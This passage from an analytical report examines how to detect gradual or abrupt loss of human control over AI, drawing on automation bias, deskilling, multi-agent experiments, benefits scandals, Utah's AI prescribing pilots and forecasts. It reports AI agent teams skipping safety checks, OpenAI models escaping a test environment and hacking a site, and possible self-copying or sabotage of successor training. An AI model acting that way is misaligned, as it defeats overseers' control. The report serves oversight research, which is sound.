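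The last row assumes that the office can decide 250 applications a day with the system running, 50 more than arrive. The delegation rate is the same in both years, but staff go from making about 1,580 correct decisions in ten days to about 540. In 2027 the office could have run without AI indefinitely by hiring a few more people. In 2029 it would have needed about twice as many staff and would have had to train them first.

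A test like this has weaknesses. If managers announce it, staff can rehearse. Staff can also get through ten days on overtime and memory when they couldn't keep that up for six months. The delays also harm applicants. Where delay is dangerous, as in a hospital, staff can instead handle a sample of cases by hand while the system keeps running. This measures their speed and accuracy but not whether the whole organisation would cope.

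### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available information contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually warned them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to give a warning, its users responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

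Wrong automated suggestions can mislead professionals too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they gave the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

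A human signature is therefore a weak safeguard if the person sees the AI's answer first. The experiments tested individuals over a short period, without real patients, so they don't measure how many errors a whole hospital would let through. A second reader who doesn't see the AI's answer might catch many of them. An institution can measure how many get through by planting known errors and tracking them to the end of the process.

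### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The best evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas and other growths that may turn into bowel cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians got worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

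A drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study only compared two periods, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year might explain part of it.

A newer trial came close to a real switch-off test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

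| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. They suggest the Polish result may reflect a temporary effect. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations in the months when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

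Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more growths with AI than without it, may never have relied on it much, in which case they would have lost little skill. The result for the inexperienced doctors is also imprecise, partly because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed. It is compatible with a fall to about 27%, a rise to about 39%, or anything in between.

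If the loss of skill is temporary, a hospital that kept its doctors could recover from a switch-off within months. But every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and those in the Polish study had far more experience. Neither study covered doctors who have worked with AI since their first day of training. These doctors would have no earlier unaided skill to recover, and a separate switch-off test would be needed to find out how well they could manage without AI.

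### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Institutions usually divide checking among several people, and firms now divide work among teams of AI agents too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

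Teams generally chose less safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The test data included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more cases. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

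The pattern changed on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. So neither a model's capability nor its behaviour when working alone was a good predictor of how a team would behave.

To look for the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents tended to stay within their assigned module, and often ignored problems outside it or left them to someone else. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed how much the agents checked but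 didn't control it, so even the 84% doesn't prove that less checking caused the worse results.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The lead appeared to help by restoring the checks, while the specification made agents more cautious but did not make them test more.

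All the models came from one company, and the experiment forced a conflict between safety and cost, so the size of the gaps doesn't carry over to human institutions. The same mechanism plausibly operates there, though, since psychologists have long found that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. An organisation can check for it by asking, for each automated process, who sees the final outcome and has the power to stop it. If no one has both, four layers of review may provide little protection.

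### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, each program in the US stock-index futures market was doing roughly what its owner had designed it to do. According to a joint report that the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published that September, an investment firm started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

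High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Prices fell by over 5% in four and a half minutes, and the fall spread to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent.

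Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, writes that the algorithms "moved too fast for human oversight". That is a fair description of those few minutes, but an automatic safeguard ended the fall in futures. At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. People had designed the pause in advance, and safeguards of this kind are probably the only form of control that works at such speeds.

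Tracking the value of buy orders could have revealed the danger slightly earlier. By 2.30 p.m., buy orders in these futures had fallen by 55% since the morning, to $2.65 billion, and the sell program was about to offer one and a half times that amount. But this signal came only 15 minutes before the pause. Exchanges could have had months of warning if they had simulated how programs that follow trading volume behave when buyers are scarce.

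The market recovered quickly, but explaining the crash took much longer. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Wrong or disproportionate decisions about childcare benefits harmed tens of thousands of families in the Netherlands over more than a decade. If parents couldn't document a small part of their own contribution, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials would examine, and for years it treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials weren't told why the model had flagged a family.

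Officials' checks can make such a model look right even when it is wrong. Suppose 5% of applications contain an error regardless of the parents' nationality, and officials examine 10% of those from Dutch parents and 30% of those from others. They will find three times as many errors per applicant among the others because they checked their applications three times as often. Examining a random sample of applications before the model went into use would have revealed this.

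Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that allowed the authority to reclaim everything. The share of successful appeals is useful in other benefit systems, but it would have been misleading here because the judges applied the same rule as the officials. A better measure was the amount reclaimed divided by the amount in doubt. If the authority reclaims €10,000 over a missing payment of €200, the ratio is 50. A list of the highest ratios would have shown which cases to examine.

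In March 2017, one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly in a large group of cases and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised its handling of the same cases that August. The court changed its interpretation 26 months later. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensating the families took years more.

### Robodebt

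Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler technology. It compared the fortnightly income reported by people on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't supply other evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The system would spread their annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then flag A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits, although they had earned nothing in those fortnights and had correctly reported that.

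Officials had used averaging before, but mainly as a reason to investigate further. Robodebt largely removed that investigation and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The damage grew because the government applied the method on a much larger scale with less checking, not because the method had become more sophisticated.

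The government could have tested the scheme on a few hundred old cases, calculating each debt once by averaging and once from actual payslips. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had already doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. From March 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, but it applied them only to the people concerned and kept using averaging on everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, and the next year the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million.

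| Case | What someone could have measured | First clear signal | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Size of automated sell orders compared with waiting buy orders | 15 minutes before trading paused | Another 15 minutes for most prices to recover |
| Childcare benefits | Amount reclaimed compared with the amount in doubt; errors in a random sample | March 2017 at the latest | Over two and a half years until the court changed course |
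| Robodebt | Debts from averaging compared with debts from payslips | Legal advice in 2014 | About five years |

A switch-off test would probably not have caught either benefits scandal, because officials in both countries still knew how to assess a claim by hand. They lacked someone who would use the objections from individual cases to change the rule for everyone. Measuring fallback capacity is therefore not enough, and reviewers should also measure the time between the first valid objection to a rule and the day the organisation corrects every case the rule affected. In Robodebt, an appeal could end a person's debt within months, but the rule stayed in use for 32 months after the first tribunal ruling.

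### Utah hands over prescribing in stages

In 2026 Utah began to let AI systems renew or issue some prescriptions, under temporary agreements that set out in advance how human review would loosen. The pilots offer a rare chance to measure a handover as it happens. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the rules for a second, in which Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. In a third, Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of that pilot.

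| Company | A physician approves before the prescription goes out | A physician reviews afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | Random samples |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly samples |

Legion's agreement also sets thresholds for loosening review. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This is far better than moving on when everyone feels comfortable, but the first test covers few cases. The AI can pass it with up to four disagreements, so a system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. And if one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance that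 none of the first 250 did.

The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the company's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company often cites 97%, which counts a case as agreement if either of two physicians approved. Adding a second physician in this way will raise almost any score. For example, if each physician independently approved 80% of renewals, at least one of them would approve 96%.

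In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a human. Physicians thought this was right 69% of the time and overly cautious otherwise. Across all cases, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. Excess caution is the safer kind of error, but the company says it can adjust the system to approve more, which could replace some of these errors with more dangerous ones. Separate agreement rates for renewals and refusals would show such a change.

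Automation bias may also raise agreement if the physician sees the AI's recommendation before deciding. The state could test this by having physicians decide a random half of the reviewed cases without seeing the recommendation. If agreement is much lower in that half, part of the official figure comes from physicians following the AI.

More recent figures suggest that people still handle most of the work. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained and KUER published, reports that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The state can also still take decisions back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, have come off the list because of safety concerns. The time between such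 a concern and the medicine's removal is the kind of correction time that the Dutch and Australian governments failed to keep short.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started a review by ten volunteer clinicians. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic note that public documents don't show that the AI can see a patient's laboratory results. If the reviewing physicians see only what the AI has collected, they and the AI could miss the same danger, and no agreement rate would reveal it.

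The final stage has the weakest monitoring. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, a physician reviews ten of them, and a fault raises the share of wrong prescriptions to 5%. The chance that the physician's sample includes a wrong prescription is 40% in the first week. Over four weeks it rises to 87%, but by then about 40 patients have received a wrong prescription. The state could choose the sample size by deciding how many such cases it is willing to accept before someone notices the fault.

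None of these figures measures fallback capacity, but the pilots offer two easy ways to measure it. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review at any time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), so the state could publish how long they wait for one. Unless the state extends it, Nolla's pilot will end on 5 October 2027, which will provide a switch-off test at no extra cost. Officials could count how many of Nolla's patients get treatment from a human clinician within, say, a month. Mello's other concern is a reason to do the same for renewals: doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and patients who stop coming may no longer have a doctor to return to.

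### Why a sudden failure doesn't identify the route

If a software update in the final stage of such a pilot stopped the system from checking one dangerous combination of medicines, hundreds of patients could get harmful renewals before the next sample. From outside, this would look like an abrupt loss of control, even though the AI would be no more capable than it was the week before. The Flash Crash and Robodebt's sudden expansion didn't need a jump in capability either.

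A sudden failure is therefore poor evidence about which route is under way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a failure has a probability of 0.5 if the abrupt route is under way, with or without the gradual one, 0.4 if only the gradual route is, and 0.2 if neither is. If the four possibilities (both routes, only the abrupt, only the gradual, neither) start at 25% each, the failure raises the probability of the abrupt route from 50% to 63% and that of the gradual route from 50% to 56%.

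How people recover from the failure is more informative. Suppose staff need three weeks to restore the service by hand, and a recovery this slow has a probability of 0.7 if the gradual route is under way and 0.2 otherwise. The probability of the gradual route then rises from 56% to 82%, and that of the abrupt route falls from 63% to 58%. Investigators usually concentrate on what triggered a failure, but they should also record how long people took to do the work themselves and whether the system's capabilities had changed in the months before.

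## What staff surveys and forecasts add

Nobody can observe how fast an AI company's researchers would work today without AI, so companies ask them to estimate it. Staff use the newest models months before outsiders do, and a survey gives an answer within days, while a benchmark trend may need another year of scores. The weakness of these surveys is that staff have to compare their actual work with how they imagine it would have gone without AI.

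### Estimates from Anthropic's staff

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The figure of 4 is a geometric mean from an April 2026 survey, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. For example, 2, 2 and 16 have an ordinary average of 6.7 but a geometric mean of 4. By autumn, the estimated uplift in informal polls was about 12, close to the tenfold uplift Cotra derived from METR's assessment.

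Even if staff exaggerate, the growth in their answers may be informative. If people always reported three times the true extra speed (the uplift minus 1), their answers would still give the right doubling time. Reported extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3 over those seven months, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months, because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Between April and October it rose from 3 to 11, doubling roughly every three months. However, the survey and the polls may have reached different people, and enthusiasm may grow as models improve.

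METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and recommended more respondents, finer response options and a different framing. With coarse options, for example, staff asked whether a model could replace a researcher could answer "no" both at an uplift of 1.5 and at an uplift of 5. A larger survey with finer options would have less random error, but it could still have a bias that all the staff share.

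A high uplift also matters for the gradual route. If the figure of 12 is right, taking AI away would cut the staff's output by more than 90%, even if they had lost none of their skills.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence of shared bias is a trial METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average they took about 20% longer with it.

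That result is less certain than later accounts made it sound. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, finds that the effect of AI varied so much that the probability of an overall slowdown is only 67% under weak prior assumptions. The trial is still a warning about self-reports, because the developers were confident of a speedup that the measurements didn't show.

The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's February 2026 update found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR believed these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. This problem gets worse as AI improves. METR has since explored a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI, using 5,305 transcripts of its own technical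 staff working with Claude Code. But this method still requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, a reported uplift of 12 would actually be 8. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to different people and much better models, but the error would have to be far larger for the actual uplift to be small.

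### Working back from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa's estimate is based not on self-reports but on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic from 2021–2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, that researchers once spent half their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. In the simplest version, research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research per person.

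The answer hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend the time they save on that work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out.

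The assumption about usefulness matters much more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI (central estimate). Correcting for that reduces Kwa's estimate of the uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code also added nothing of value, the uplift would be only 1.5. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by sampling old and new code, removing every unnecessary line, and comparing what is left.

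Kwa's estimate is somewhat lower than the uplift of 4 that staff reported in April, but it is harder to reconcile with the autumn figure of 12. On the same assumptions, an uplift of 12 from coding alone would require 144 times as much code as before. So either AI now speeds up much besides coding, or 12 is too high. Time records for planning experiments and interpreting results would help to show which.

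### What a forecast made in advance adds

Uplift estimates are more useful when someone has predicted them. Forecasters can't change an earlier prediction to fit the result, so a new measurement tests the model of the future they used. Even if that model gave the result a low probability, the result counts against it only if a rival model gave the result a higher probability.

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. By METR's central figures, AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 by autumn 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4% in his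 model-based forecast.

Suppose the speed-up had a 30% probability under a rival model with a stronger feedback loop, compared with 4% under the original model, and the two models had seemed equally credible in August. If the speed-up is a fact, the probability that the rival model is right rises from 50% to 88%. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration. If METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it was real and a 10% chance when it wasn't, the rival's probability would rise only to 71%. All these numbers except the 4% are invented, but they show why the surprise should move forecasts a good deal without settling the matter.

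### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The forecasters had already revised their dates earlier in the year. One of their milestones is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

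The November update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when it would be reached.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
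| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they urgently want one.

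The methods' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's recent figures and two use its staff's own estimates. The February date also has weak support because it comes from the few simulations that happened to match METR's figure, in a model that had just made a bad prediction. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, selecting its fastest runs won't fix it. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the cause of the bad prediction but reached no firm conclusion.

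In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. The August estimate was 70% to 90%. However, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's figure may be too high, or AI may speed up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. Naam's comparison fits the second explanation. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, so AI may be helping mostly with many short tasks that people direct.

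Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He distinguishes the date when an AI system exists from the date when it changes the physical world and the date when people can no longer alter the course of events. He thinks the last of these could fall in 2027 but considers it unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described a slow failure, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts concern loss of control itself, but a trend in uplift supports them only if faster research quickly leads to systems that people can't stop.

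### A panel with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters by their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting. In April and May 2026, the institute asked about AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks. To meet the definition, the AI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

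Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much higher, at 35% to 65% before 2028, even though its definition is stricter.

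The panel's record on capability is a reason to doubt the late dates. Its median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Experts expected eight hours by 2030. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%, and the current trend would reach eight hours at 80% in early 2027.

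The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar result from an earlier survey. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% meant five problems out of 15.

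Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern more widely. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. Forecasts of AI use were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

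So the panel's forecasts deserve less weight on benchmark scores than on the economy, but underestimating benchmark scores doesn't prove that its 2050 date is wrong. A model may pass coding tests long before it can do 90% of a lawyer's or manager's tasks. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results. Asking the same people the same question again would show how much of the gap comes from newer evidence.

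The exact wording of a forecast question also matters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discovered that the institute had misreported the answers to an earlier question. The question asked what share of the panel would later judge each scenario closest to reality, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. It later corrected this. The 2026 question asks for the probability that panellists will agree, which could happen years after the capability appears.

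### Capability, adoption or institutions?

Slow adoption can't directly explain the gap between 2027 and 2050, because neither definition requires firms to use the AI. The disagreement is mainly about capability, especially whether rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers will spread to everything else. Success on long, open-ended projects in several professions, with experts grading the work blind, would settle it better than another coding benchmark.

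METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) comes closer to separating capability from its consequences. In this pilot study, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. Progress here means growth in "effective compute", which combines greater computing power with better algorithms. A threefold acceleration would mean as much growth in two years as there was in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

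| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

AI success on month-long projects would remove most of the disagreement about acceleration. The superforecasters gave such success a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts gave it a ratio close to 1. A month of work is about 170 hours, which METR's time horizon will reach around September 2027 if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months. METR would still have to test open-ended projects separately.

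The extreme events included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and an increase in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The gap between experts and superforecasters remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts mostly thought that such an acceleration implied AI with general human-level ability, and that this would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extremes. The percentages are unreliable because there were so few participants, some of whom may have misunderstood the questions, but their written reasons show a real disagreement about institutions and the physical economy.

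The share of work that firms give to AI, and how soon after a model's release they do so, would be evidence on adoption. The useful measure for institutions is how long a company or government takes to restrict a dangerous system after the first clear warning. If capability rises as fast as the AI Futures Project expects but these response times also get shorter, the superforecasters' confidence in human intervention will look more justified.

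Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a much poorer record on politics, economics and culture. The AI Futures Project's success with trends is therefore weaker evidence that it can forecast a loss of control. The panel did better on the economy than the technologists' reputation might suggest, but avoiding an early forecast of mass unemployment was a fairly easy test.

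The panel also forecast junior hiring, which matters for gradual loss of control. At the 15 top technology companies, 7% of new hires had up to a year's experience in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expects a similar share through 2040. Today's juniors are the people who could take work back from AI in ten years, so a further fall would be an early sign that fewer people will be able to do so, unless firms were recruiting those skills elsewhere. Companies could report this figure every quarter, and it would remain useful even if the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher proved wrong.

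## How monitoring should differ under each route

Changes in junior hiring could give years of warning before a gradual loss of control, but hiring might hardly change before an abrupt one. The table compares nine indicators. The column on what anyone measures today is factual, but the expected readings and lead times are judgements because nobody has observed either route from start to finish.

| Indicator | Gradual route | Abrupt route | Both | Lead time | Who holds the data | Measured today? | How it could mislead |
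|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score of the newest internal model | Old trend | Slope keeps rising | Slope keeps rising | Months | AI companies | Yes, but mostly unpublished | Tests favour work that a computer can check |
| Pretraining loss | Old trend | Falls faster and faster | Falls faster and faster | Months | AI companies | Yes, and two companies have published it | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
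| AI's uplift to researchers | Levels off or rises slowly | Rises with each model | Rises with each model | Months | AI companies | Roughly, from staff estimates | Staff misjudge their own speed |
| Cases of AI evading controls, per unit of work | Steady | Rises with each model | Rises with each model | Weeks or none | AI companies | Partly | Better detection raises the count |
| Share of AI-led research that staff can explain | Falls over years | Falls soon after a strong new model | Falls, and stays low even if AI output drops | Months to years | AI companies | No | Staff can study for the audit |
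| Planted errors that officials catch | Falls over years | Steady | Falls over years | Years | Public offices and firms | Only in experiments | Officials may learn to spot planted cases |
| Time to restore a service without AI | Longer every year | Steady | Longer every year | Years | Public offices and firms | Hardly anywhere | Staff can rehearse |
| Groups of people able to settle a decision without AI | Fewer every year | Steady | Fewer every year | Years | Governments and company boards | No | AI may choose the options |
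| Junior hiring in exposed jobs | Falls for years | Little change at first | Falls for years | Five to ten years | Employers and statistical offices | Yes | Recessions also reduce it |

The table omits the delegation rate because it would rise in every column. The best pair of measures is probably the capability score and the time to restore a service, since each should respond strongly to one route and weakly to the other. They need very different monitoring because the score can change within weeks at a handful of companies, while the ability to restore a service changes over years in thousands of offices.

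### How often to measure capability

METR's time horizon currently doubles every 3.6 months, so over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6).

| Time between measurements | Growth in between |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

A regulator that measured once a year could see a horizon of one hour at one reading and ten hours at the next, with no chance to act in between. With quarterly readings it would see 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.7 and 10 hours.

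Slow publication adds to the gap. METR's doubts about Anthropic's models of 15 July took 16 weeks to reach the public. If quarterly results took as long, the public could be 6.7 months behind, and the horizon would have grown 3.6-fold in that time. A feedback loop would also shorten the doubling time, and at 1.8 months, a quarter would bring as much growth as half a year does now. It would therefore be safer to tie the testing schedule to progress than to the calendar. A company could run cheap tests every week, and the full set whenever those suggest a sizeable gain and at least once a month.

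Frequent measurement is much better at catching a jump than a change in slope. The best public ECI score rises by about 1.2 points a month, which is less than the usual error in a single model's score. A jump of 7 points above the trend, like the one seen with Claude Mythos Preview, would show up in a single measurement, but a rise in slope from 14 to 20 points a year would take most of a year to confirm, however frequent the measurements.

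The measurements also have to cover unreleased models, because tracking only released ones can miss gains in capability. Kaplan's charts of December 2026 include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company had released none of them, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model.

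### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked a site where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, long before release. And much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

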